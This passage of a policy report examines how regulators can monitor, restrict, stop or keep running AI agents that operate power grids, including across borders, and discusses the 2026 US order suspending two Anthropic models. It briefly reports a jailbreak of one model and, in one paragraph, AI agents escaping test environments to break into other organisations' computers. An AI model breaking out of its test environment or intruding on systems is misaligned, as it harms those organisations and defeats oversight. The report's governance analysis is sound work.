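Restricting the agent is best when *p* is between 2.5% and 40%, and stopping it is best above that. If a storm tripled the harm from manual operation to 150,000 customer-hours, restricting the agent would be better than stopping it even if the regulator were certain of the fault. Regulators won't have such precise figures during a blackout, but they can ask operators in advance for rough estimates, including how many hours their staff could manage without the agent.

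### Other ways to restrain an agent

| Order | When it works best | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | The agent could do serious harm at any moment, and the fallback is ready | Too few people or too little spare capacity to take over |
| Reduced permissions | The cause is still uncertain | The fault may lie in something the agent can still do |
| Return to an earlier version | Trouble began soon after an update | The old version may have security flaws or no longer suit the system |
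| Isolation of one site | A local cause, such as a bad sensor or an intruder | Other sites with the same fault carry on |

California has reduced the permissions of driverless taxis during an investigation. In August 2023, a day after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, the Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 by night. This put fewer people at risk while the department investigated, but each remaining car was as likely to make a mistake as before. For grid agents, reducing the largest change each one can make would usually be better than running fewer of them, because it limits the damage from each mistake.

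The Airbus case shows that returning to an earlier version can work well. Airlines still had the old software, and regulators had already approved it. An operator that reaches its model over the internet has less control, because the provider may have retired the old version. Even if that version is available, it may not work with tools the operator has since changed. Operators could routinely test the previous version in a simulator, so that they know before an emergency whether it still runs.

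Changing versions can also destroy evidence. Under the AI Act, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The Commission's draft guidance counts software updates as alterations. The provider doesn't need the authorities' permission, so saving a copy of the failed version and its logs and telephoning the regulator need not delay an urgent fix by more than a few minutes.

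Isolation can be faster still. California's AB 1777 lets emergency officials send a driverless-car company a digital boundary around an emergency scene. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. The law's main requirements took effect in July 2026, too late for the power cut. A grid regulator could ask for something similar, such as a standard command that removes an agent's access to one substation without affecting the rest of its work. Cutting off the substation itself would be risky, because the power it carries would move to neighbouring lines.

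### Should regulators monitor agents continuously?

Gardhouse and colleagues criticise oversight that happens only at intervals, and some evidence from inside government supports them. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six officials from six German agencies. Compliance teams there usually got involved when a project started or changed, and stopped after approving it. Schmitz and colleagues argue that agents generate too many events for a separate team to follow, so the departments using the agents have to do more of the oversight, with some central coordination.

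This evidence comes from only six interviews, about agencies' use of technology in their own work, not the regulation of companies. But a similar division would make sense for infrastructure. Each operator's control room staff would watch that operator's agents, and the regulator would look for patterns across operators that staff in a single control room can't see.

The regulator needs less data for this than one might expect. An operator could send the live information described earlier as short messages, one for each action or change and another whenever a safety check blocks a command. Blocked commands are probably the most informative, because they reveal mistakes before they do harm.

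Suppose ten operators use the same model, and each sees an average of one blocked command a day, at random times. In any given hour, an operator has about a 4% chance of seeing at least one. If the blocks at different operators are independent, five or more of the ten will see one in the same hour about once every five years. A regulator that saw this in calm weather would have good reason to suspect the model. During a storm, it would have to consider the weather first, since a storm could confuse several agents at once.

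Software can reduce the staff needed to monitor agents, which helps answer the objection that regulators lack the money and skills. If 50 operators each had an agent that acted 1,800 times a day, the regulator would receive 90,000 messages a day. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take 250 hours. If software picked out one in 1,000, and an analyst spent ten minutes on each, the work would take 15 hours a day. Keeping two analysts on duty around the clock would take about ten people. At $200,000 a year each, they would cost $2 million a year, or $40,000 per operator, before the cost of the software.

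Most large utilities could afford that, but finding the people would be harder. *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) describes an agency that was still rebuilding its staff in September. Analysts for this job would also need to understand power grids and AI models. Reliability coordinators already have engineers on duty day and night, so they could watch the messages and alert the regulator, which would then not need to build a new control room.

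Critics also worry that a regulator that watches an operator's data could share the blame for a failure. After a blackout, the operator could argue that the regulator had seen the same data and raised no alarm. The regulator might then be reluctant to investigate a decision that its own analysts had seen and accepted. A law could partly address this by stating that receiving data doesn't amount to approving what the agent does. Nuclear regulation works in a similar way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors permanently at power plants, yet the plant's owner remains responsible for safety. Lawmakers could also give the investigation to a separate body, as the US does for aviation accidents. The regulator would still need enough qualified staff to monitor the data, because it would deserve some of the blame if it ignored an obvious warning.

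Security is the most serious objection, because a database covering many operators would show an intruder where to attack. In January 2024, for example, hackers broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security assessments. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken the data, but warned companies that they might have. A monitoring system could reduce the danger by leaving detailed logs, network diagrams and relay settings with the operators, and collecting messages over links that can't carry commands back.

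The list of which operators share a model would still be valuable to an attacker who had found a flaw in that model, but the regulator needs it to warn those operators. The regulator could store the list apart from the live messages, and its staff could practise using it so that they can reach all the operators within minutes.

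## What changes when a system is hosted in one country and operates in another?

When part of a system is hosted abroad, the regulator in the country where it operates can usually still have it stopped, because the operator can disconnect it. The regulator is more likely to lose the power to find out what went wrong and to keep the system running. Keeping systems running became a practical concern in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two AI models for all users worldwide within hours.

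### What can lie abroad

Suppose a grid operator uses an agent to relieve overloaded lines. The agent's provider may be in one country, its servers in another, and the staff who help with difficult cases in a third. The agent may call foreign companies' tools, such as a weather service. A foreign parent company may own the provider's local branch or the operator.

| What lies abroad | Inspection and logs | Power to stop the system | Power to keep it running |
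|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The regulator needs the provider's cooperation to see test results or the version that failed | Kept, through the operator | Lost, because the provider or its government can withdraw the model |
| Servers | Inspectors can't enter the building, but the operator can keep its own copy of requests and answers | Kept, through the operator | Lost if the host country closes the servers or the connection fails |
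| Remote staff | The regulator can't easily check their training or question them after an accident | Kept, through the operator | Weakened, because the system may stall without their help |
| Tools | Each tool's company holds its own records, and the regulator may not know the tool exists | Kept, because the operator can block the tool | Weakened, because the agent may work badly without it |
| Owner | Local records stay within reach, but head office's may not | Kept, through the local company | Weakened, because the owner can close the service |

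The third column is accurate only if every command passes through something the operator controls. If a manufacturer has its own connection to the equipment, the operator may not be able to block commands sent through it, or even see them.

Records can be hard to get even without the added problem of distance. After the Iberian blackout, investigators struggled to get good data from companies in Spain. But a Spanish authority can at least take a Spanish company to court in Spain. A grid regulator normally has no such power over a foreign AI company, although the EU's AI Act applies to foreign providers that sell in the EU.

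Owning the equipment doesn't guarantee control of it either. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) separates legal sovereignty, which covers ownership, jurisdiction and access rights, from operational sovereignty, the ability to observe a system, decide what it should do and make it do so. An operator with legal sovereignty still lacks operational sovereignty if it relies on an outside company to monitor its equipment or carry out its commands. A state-owned grid could be in this position if its staff no longer did redispatch themselves and relied on an agent running abroad.

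A provider can also cut off service without an order from any government. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) gives the example of SpaceX, which limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite service on its own terms. A contract offers some protection against a provider's own decision to cut off service, but it can't override an order from the provider's government.

### The order of June 12, 2026

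Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to find and fix weaknesses in software. Two days later, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, or a way around the safeguards, for Fable. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

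On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and, without describing the threat, gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic would need a licence to supply them and would face penalties for doing so without one.

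By about 10 p.m., the US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models had cut off Americans too. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could comply only by blocking everyone. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that customers also shared one cloud service, which made it impractical to apply a nationality rule to only some of them.

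The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the most likely legal basis is a 2018 export-control law, under which the Commerce Department can privately tell a company by letter that it needs a licence. The department had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular buyers in China, but an order covering every foreign national had no precedent.

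Officials said they had tried to avoid imposing export controls on Anthropic. One told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said that the government had warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken, and that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had refused to fix the problem or pull the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. The officials feared that Fable's hacking skills would reach people who shouldn't have them. One told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences.

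Anthropic disputed both the danger and the process. It said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, and that the jailbreak had revealed only routine weaknesses that other models could find. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a weakness, but all eight other models Anthropic tested on that task could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

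Anthropic has the better case on the technical question because it named the models it tested, while the government published no evidence. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who saw Amazon's report, also thought the response went well beyond what the report justified. But Anthropic ran those tests itself after the order, so officials had to decide that Friday without the results. Pausing a three-day-old model for a week would have done most customers little harm.

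Whoever was right, the officials' stated reasons concerned US national security. No one on those calls had a duty to consider the effects on a railway or power grid in another country.

On June 26, the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. On June 30, it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and it promised the government earlier access to future models. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) reports that in the June 26 letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements again.

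### The effect on users and operators

The written order arrived at 11:21 on Friday night, Paris and Berlin time, and Fable was unavailable by about 4 on Saturday morning. An operator there whose agent was built on Fable would have had to switch to its fallback with only the night shift on duty, probably before anyone could explain why the agent had stopped.

Two facts limited the harm. Fable had been available for only three days, so few companies can have built it into anything important. Anthropic's other models also kept working, so a customer could have switched to an older one. For a grid agent, that would have been a hasty fix, because it would have given an untested model the same tools and permissions. An operator that had already tested its agent with a second model would have been much better off, unless the order also covered that model.

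Some organisations that run infrastructure almost certainly lost a security tool while Mythos was unavailable. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that when Mythos returned on June 26, it went first to about 100 US organisations that Anthropic said "operate and defend critical infrastructure". The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5* states directly that the models vanished from infrastructure companies' systems overnight. Neither account names an operator that lost access or describes any harm to a power, transport or telephone service. But operators have little reason to publicise such a problem, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that no harm occurred.

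A host country is also likely to restore service to its own infrastructure first, so operators abroad should plan for longer interruptions than domestic operators. On June 30, four days after those US organisations regained access to Mythos, Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access for its other partners, including international ones.

Users' nationality could also cause problems inside the host country. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. If Anthropic had been able to enforce the order selectively, a US utility would have had to keep a Canadian engineer on the night shift away from the agent, which could have kept running without its only qualified supervisor.

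### Calls for sovereign AI

Several governments want "sovereign AI", which usually means models and computing capacity under their own country's control. Two days after the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called it "something that can happen with over-reliance on certain models", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). He blamed nobody for the cutoff but said it would be wrong not to learn from it and diversify.

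The order strengthened existing plans. Canada had announced a $2.3 billion AI strategy, including a national supercomputer, on June 4, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. The European Commission had presented its technology sovereignty package at the start of June. Church (2026), in *The European Commission’s tech sovereignty proposal and the move to digital deglobalisation*, quotes the Commission's view that Europe can't depend on others for technologies that keep "our energy grids stable".

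Some of those calling for sovereign AI would profit from it. Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with Anthropic. In *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice* (2026), he argues that the cutoff exposed a dangerous dependence on a handful of large companies. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, had less to gain from criticising the order. He told Axios that it undercut the administration's own programme to sell American AI abroad (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

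Chavez doubts that changing the service's owner would solve the problem, because a European-owned service may still run on American chips, software and models. The objection is fair, but some of these inputs matter more than others. A chip keeps working after its maker's government bans further sales, and so does a model whose files are on the operator's own machines. An operator can go a few weeks without software updates before the risk becomes serious. A model reached over the internet stops working as soon as access is cut off. An operator could judge its exposure to a foreign government by listing what its agent needs from abroad and estimating how long the agent would run without each item.

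### Foreign control of equipment at home

One risk of hosting a system abroad is that someone there could control equipment in the country where it operates. Solar inverters, which turn the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses, are a clear example. Many connect to their manufacturer over the internet so that it can monitor them and update their software. A manufacturer with that access may also be able to switch them off.

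One home solar system hardly matters to a grid, but a single command could reach many thousands of them. If 400,000 homes each produce 5 kilowatts at midday, together they supply 2,000 megawatts, about as much generation as Spain lost in the 20 seconds before its grid separated from the rest of Europe. A healthy grid might survive such a loss, and Spain's voltage was already unsettled, but the comparison shows why governments care about rooftop equipment.

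Lithuania passed a law in November 2024 to stop manufacturers from countries it considers a threat, chiefly China, from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts. The law restricts remote control directly, which a rule about where data is stored would not do. Its threshold excludes ordinary rooftop systems, but if one manufacturer could switch them all off, the lost output could equal that of a large power station.

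This danger exists even without AI, because a manufacturer could send the command through conventional software, by mistake or under orders. If the manufacturer let an AI agent manage its inverters, the agent's mistakes could also reach every country where they had been sold. A grid regulator that had approved no AI agents might then have one acting on its grid.

Remote assistance to driverless cars raises a milder version of the same worry. Waymo has acknowledged that some of the remote assistants who advise its US cars work in the Philippines. A Californian regulator can't easily visit their workplace, check how tired they are or interview them after a crash. The driving software can reject their advice, which limits the danger from a malicious or careless assistant. Their location would matter much more if they could steer the cars.

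Losing contact with remote assistants abroad may be the greater risk. If a damaged cable had cut off half of Waymo's assistants in February, each of the others would have had about 86 cars to help instead of 43. They might manage on a quiet afternoon but not during a power cut like San Francisco's. Before approving the use of foreign staff, a regulator could ask the company to run its service for a day without them.

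### Europe seeks facts from two American companies

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's reached three organisations. The European Commission's response gives an idea of how quickly a regulator can get facts from companies abroad, although neither company's agents were running infrastructure.

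Both companies published accounts of what had happened. The Commission's AI Office judged the documents they had shared voluntarily insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had broken into any organisations based in the EU, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

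News of the requests came in mid-October, about eleven weeks after Anthropic disclosed its incidents. The Commission was then still trying to find out whether anyone in its territory had suffered a break-in. A grid regulator investigating a blackout would want that kind of information within an hour.

No formal investigation had opened by December 6. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to begin in December or January.

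It is also unclear whether the AI Act applies. Lawyers contest its reach because the Act exempts research and the agents escaped during tests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This matters to operators because an agent that escapes from a test could break into a control system just as one in commercial use could. If the exemption covers these incidents, European authorities may have to rely on what the company chooses to tell them.

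The Commission has unusual leverage because it can fine both companies and they want to sell in a very large market. A small country's grid regulator has neither advantage. Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, argue that making rules for a technology is different from controlling what makes it powerful. The inquiries so far suggest that even a regulator with strong legal powers needs months to get the facts.

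### Why keeping data at home does not settle control

Many organisations respond to these worries by keeping their data in their own country. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes controls from Amazon, OpenAI and Google that limit AI processing to chosen regions, and rates such controls as ready to use. But it also cites research by Hawkins and colleagues that distinguishes between the location of the computers, the home country of the provider and the home country of the chip company. Regional controls only determine where the computers are.

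The June order restricted who could use the models, so running them in a European data centre would not have preserved access for a European utility.

Local storage also does not fully settle who can read the data. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities make a US provider hand over data it holds abroad. Chavez notes that Microsoft disclosed a European business customer's content in the second half of 2025. If only the customer holds the encryption key, the provider can hand over only scrambled files. This works well for stored data, but an AI model normally has to process readable data. Newer hardware can protect data during processing, though Chavez does not consider it a complete answer yet.

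Agents add a further difficulty because they call other companies' tools as they work. Suppose a Portuguese grid operator keeps all its records in Lisbon, and its agent finds an overloaded line:

1. The agent reads the flow on each line from the database in Lisbon.
2. It sends the figures to a language model in a Dublin data centre that an American company runs.
3. The model needs the air temperature along the line, so the agent asks a British weather service.
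4. The agent sends a proposed remedy to a power-flow solver on a server in the United States.
5. The solver finds no problem, and the agent tells a Portuguese power station to reduce its output.

The database never left Lisbon, but companies in three other countries handled part of the decision. The operator could restrict what it sends them, but would find it harder to guard against wrong data they send back. A rule about where data is stored wouldn't stop the weather service from reporting 22 degrees on a 38-degree afternoon, which would lead the agent to assume that the line could safely carry more power than it can.

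L. Jones makes the legal version of this argument in *Agentic Tool Sovereignty*, published by the European Law Blog in 2025. In *The EU AI Act bends for agentic AI. It need not break*, Donnelly summarises Jones's case that the AI Act's compliance framework is "structurally inadequate" for agents that call outside tools across jurisdictions. The Act requires written agreements with suppliers, but these are little help when an agent picks a tool while it works, because the tool may come from a company that has signed nothing and doesn't know it is part of the system. This adds to the problem of many hands mentioned earlier, since none of the companies has the full record of what the agent did.

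Donnelly, whose company sells AI compliance software, accepts much of this but thinks Jones goes too far. The Act's definition of an AI system clearly covers agents, and the EU could deal with many of the practical problems through technical standards and guidance. Covering tool companies that don't know they are involved would probably require new legislation. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) similarly finds that existing EU law addresses agents' use of tools in principle, though applying it needs more work.

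Jones's argument is strongest for a general-purpose assistant that can use any tool it finds on the internet. A grid operator has no good reason to allow that. The operator can give the agent a fixed list of tools, sign a contract with each supplier and block everything else, which removes most of the legal problem. But a supplier on the list may rely on other suppliers. The British weather service might buy its forecasts from a company in a fourth country and switch to another without telling anyone in Lisbon.

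Some industries can reduce the risk by removing sensitive details before data crosses a border. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a study of financial companies, finds that the connection to the AI model is the hardest one to keep within a country, and describes software that removes personal data before a request reaches the model. A bank's agent can often do its job without a customer's name, but a grid agent needs the actual flow on each line, which is the information an attacker would want. The operator could replace substation names with codes, but someone who knew the network might still recognise it from the pattern of flows.

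Outside tools also make a failure harder to investigate. *AI Agents Across the Atlantic* warns that they make the chain of an agent's actions less visible. In the Portuguese example, the operator could record every request and response, so investigators in Lisbon would soon find the figure of 22 degrees. To learn why it was wrong, they would need records from the weather company in Britain, and perhaps from its supplier, but neither company has to answer to a Portuguese grid regulator.

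## Which oversight arrangements suit systems that cross borders?

No single arrangement lets a country see what a foreign AI system is doing, stop it when necessary and otherwise keep it running. Laws and inspections help mostly before a failure, and alerts between control rooms help during one. If a foreign government or company cuts off access to the model, the agent keeps working only if the operator already controls a copy. Most countries therefore need a combination of arrangements, and the right one depends on their size and on whether they share a power grid with their neighbours.

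### Applying local law abroad

The EU's AI Act applies to providers that sell AI systems or general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. It also covers systems whose output people use in the EU, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain. A Canadian company whose agent sends switching plans to a Spanish grid operator therefore falls under the Act even if all its computers are in Toronto.

A foreign provider must appoint a representative in the EU before selling a general-purpose AI model there. The representative keeps the model's technical documents and answers the authorities' questions. If the provider breaks the rules, the representative must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes the EU's AI Act online. Free open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risks. Foreign providers of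 high-risk systems will also need a representative.

The representative gives a regulator a local address and someone who has to reply. But that person usually can't restore an old version of a model. If the representative resigns, as the Act requires, the regulator also loses its local contact during the dispute.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has worked in much the same way since 2018. It has a poor record against companies with little to lose in Europe. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-recognition database from photos it found online. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview had no office in the EU and called the Dutch fine unenforceable. The Dutch authority then began looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable.

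A large AI company with many European customers has much more reason to comply, and even the smallest EU member benefits from the size of the whole market. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that if a provider won't cooperate, authorities can also ask other companies to restrict the connections through which software reaches its model. The Commission, however, has to rely on national authorities for any use of physical force.

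These powers help to keep a system out of the country, but they cannot make a provider stay. European law therefore could not have kept Anthropic's two models available to European customers after the US order of June 2026.

### Dividing the work between home and host

Bank supervisors have divided cross-border work since 1975, after the failure of a German bank, Herstatt, caused losses abroad. The home authority supervises the bank as a whole, while the host authority watches its local business. For AI, the host country's regulator would supervise the provider, and the country of operation's regulator would supervise the operator. (Bankers use "host" the other way round, for the country where a foreign bank does business.)

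The main weakness of relying on a home authority is that it may lack the money, staff or motive to protect people abroad, and the law may not hold its country responsible. Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank, took online savings from more than 300,000 people in Britain through a branch, so Iceland's small regulator had most of the responsibility for supervising it. When the bank failed in October 2008, Iceland's deposit guarantee fund could not repay the British savers. Britain froze the bank's British assets under an anti-terrorism law and repaid the savers itself. In 2013 a European court ruled that Iceland had not broken the deposit guarantee rules.

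Aviation has a better record because countries can overrule an aircraft's home authority on their own territory. They usually accept its safety certificates. But after a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, China grounded the aircraft on March 11 and the EU on March 12, while the US regulator still considered it safe. The US grounded it on March 13 and allowed flights again in November 2020. The EU followed in January 2021 after its own review. The EU could disagree because it had its own engineers. A small country could have grounded the aircraft just as easily, but would have struggled to judge whether Boeing had fixed it.

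Aviation also has a useful rule that the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the country where it was designed has a right to take part. No similar treaty exists for AI agents, but one would let the country that suffered a blackout lead the investigation, while the provider's host country brought in the company's engineers and records.

The main advantage of this arrangement is that the host country's authority can enter the provider's offices and give it orders. But it works only if the host country has made an authority responsible for doing so. The US has no federal regulator responsible for how American AI affects foreign power grids, so a Portuguese regulator with an urgent problem would not know whom to call.

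### Overseeing critical suppliers directly

European financial supervisors directly oversee some technology suppliers under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Banks, insurers and other financial companies list their technology contracts in registers, which supervisors use to find suppliers that support important work at many companies and would be hard to replace. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first list of these suppliers in November 2025. It has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

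Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the list. At a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, officials suggested that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who helps direct the oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining. They may prefer dealing with one overseer to answering separate questions from hundreds of banks.

The European Supervisory Authorities' *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* (2025), a guide to the system, explains that the overseers can request information, investigate, inspect premises and recommend changes, for example to how a supplier rolls out updates. A supplier faces penalties for ignoring a formal request for information, but not for ignoring a simple one. Supervisors may allow three to six months for a simple fix and one or two years for a complex one.

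A supplier can also reject a recommendation. If its reasons are poor, the overseers publish its name and describe the problem. National supervisors can then warn banks and, as a last resort, make them suspend or stop using the service. That threat is least convincing against the suppliers that matter most, since supervisors chose them for oversight partly because they are hard to replace.

To make foreign suppliers easier to oversee, DORA requires them to set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation if they want to keep serving financial companies in the EU, as the law firm A&L Goodbody's *DORA* explains. DORA's article *Exercise of the powers of the Lead Overseer outside the Union* (2022) allows inspections outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the foreign authority does not object. If overseers can't inspect, they have to work from the documents they already have.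 *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that control over cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

After one year of oversight, it is too early to know whether DORA has made suppliers more reliable, but it has produced better information. ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* counts 3,383 major incidents. About a third affected more than one country, and most had little direct effect on customers.

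DORA, the EU's digital resilience law for the financial sector, does not cover a cloud company's services to a power grid. Energy regulators could copy its system, and the best part to copy first would be the registers that firms must keep of their contracts with technology suppliers. Without such registers, nobody knows when ten grid operators rely on the same model.

### Local hosting and data embassies

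With local hosting, the agent and its model run on computers that the operator or its government controls. Updates take effect only when the operator installs them, so it has time to test them first. According to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, training a large model requires thousands of connected chips in one place, but a finished model is easier to run at multiple sites. A country can therefore host a grid agent even if it cannot train the agent's model.

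Local hosting requires the provider to hand over the model's files, which companies with the most capable models seldom do, so it often means using an open-weight model. The operator then needs its own engineers to fix security flaws and replace the model when it becomes outdated. For a narrow job such as checking maintenance plans, a slightly weaker model that staff understand well may be the better choice.

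A data embassy is a set of computers that a country keeps abroad under legal protection like an embassy's. Estonia signed the first data embassy agreement, with Luxembourg, in 2017. It keeps copies of important government registers in a Luxembourg data centre, and Luxembourg's authorities may not enter Estonia's part of the centre without permission. Monaco made a similar agreement in 2021. No public emergency has yet forced Estonia to rely on its copies, so the arrangement has not had a real test.

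Ukraine provides stronger evidence that moving systems abroad can help. As Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine moved critical government data and services to commercial clouds in other countries, according to an essay for the US think tank CEPA by Roberto Baldoni, the first head of Italy's national cybersecurity agency. Friendly companies and governments helped Ukraine do this, but a country in a dispute with its provider's government could not count on such help.

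A data embassy could be especially useful for restoring a grid, because it would still have power during a blackout at home. But staff would need a working connection to reach it, and telephone networks often fail within hours of a blackout. An embassy agreement also protects only what is inside the embassy, so it would not require an American company to supply next year's model.

### Duties to notify and assist

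On April 28, 1986, a worker set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. The radiation had come from Chernobyl, where a reactor had exploded two days earlier. The Soviet Union announced the accident only that evening. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others at once of a nuclear accident that might affect them. A second convention covers requests for help.

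The duty to notify works only if a government admits that something has happened. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106 at levels too low to harm anyone there. Scientists traced it to the area around the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied responsibility, and no country reported an accident.

Power grids need much faster warnings. At 3:01 a.m. on September 28, 2003, a tree caused a Swiss line carrying power to Italy to fail. A second Swiss line took on part of the load, which it could carry for only about 15 minutes. Swiss staff telephoned their Italian colleagues at 3:11 and asked them to import less power. The Italians did so within ten minutes, but the call had come too late and the requested reduction was too small. The second line failed at 3:25, and almost all of Italy lost power.

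Europe's grid operators now share live warnings about the state of their networks, and regional centres help them check plans in advance. Operators also help one another recover from blackouts. About half an hour after the Iberian blackout in April 2025, Spain had reconnected lines to France and Morocco, which helped it restart its grid.

For cyber incidents, the EU has one network of national technical teams and another, EU-CyCLONe, of senior officials who manage large crises. The technical teams' first big test was WannaCry, a malicious program that locked computers around the world in May 2017. The officials' network is newer, and its public record consists mostly of exercises. Neither network is an obvious place to report a mistake that an AI agent makes while using its own valid password. Governments could fix this with little effort by adding incidents involving AI agents to what these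 networks report.

Notification costs little, doesn't require anyone to give up authority, and can take only minutes between control rooms. But an alert doesn't repair anything by itself, so each recipient needs to be able to act on it.

### International law and UN norms

In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the US, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Under the norms, states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, and they should respond to appropriate requests for help. The UN General Assembly called on all countries to follow the norms. That December, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

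Most of these norms concern deliberate acts, but an agent's mistakes are the more likely problem. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security essay from the non-profit Partnership on AI, argues that older international law may help. States arguably have a duty to take care when they let companies develop and use AI agents on their territory, and that duty could cover malfunctions as well as misuse. But the essay acknowledges that a company's agent is not acting for a state, and that states are usually responsible only for harm they could foresee. *AI Agents & Global Governance*, the Partnership on AI paper behind the essay, lists weak enforcement and unclear liability among the remaining gaps.

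The duty is binding, but countries can take decades to enforce it. In 1946, two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. Britain and Albania did not settle the compensation until 1992.

International law has one advantage over the other arrangements because it covers countries that have no agreement with each other. A small state can use the 11 norms to justify a request for help or to win support from others. Since 2024 the UN has also kept a directory of government contacts for serious cyber incidents, which could be more useful than the norms during an emergency. More than 100 countries have joined the directory.

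### The six arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who can see the logs | Who can stop the system | Who can keep it running | How quickly | If the two governments quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local law applied abroad | Local regulator, after a formal request | Local regulator, through the operator or by blocking access | Only the provider | Days to months | The provider may ignore the law or leave the market |
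| Home and host authorities | Host country's authority, which may share them | Each authority, for the companies it supervises | Host country's authority, if it has the power and the will | Hours if both have someone on duty, otherwise days or longer | Each authority puts its own country first |
| Direct oversight of suppliers | Overseer, with limits on inspections abroad | Customers' supervisors, as a last resort | Only the provider | Months to two years for most changes | The foreign authority can block inspections, but the local subsidiary remains |
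| Local hosting | Operator and local regulator | Operator | Operator | Seconds to minutes | The agent keeps running but may get no updates |
| Duties to notify and assist | Nobody gains access, but others receive a summary | Each operator, for its own agent | Nobody directly, though neighbours can send power | Minutes between control rooms, up to a day for formal notices | Warnings may arrive late or not at all |
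| International law and UN norms | Nobody gains access | Nobody directly | Nobody directly | Years | The law still applies, but a court usually needs both countries' consent |

Under every arrangement, the operator can stop its own agent if all commands pass through equipment the operator controls. The arrangements differ more in who can see the provider's records and who can keep the agent running. Only local hosting gives the country of operation reliable control over both, though the provider's training records still stay abroad.

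### An unsafe update at 02:00

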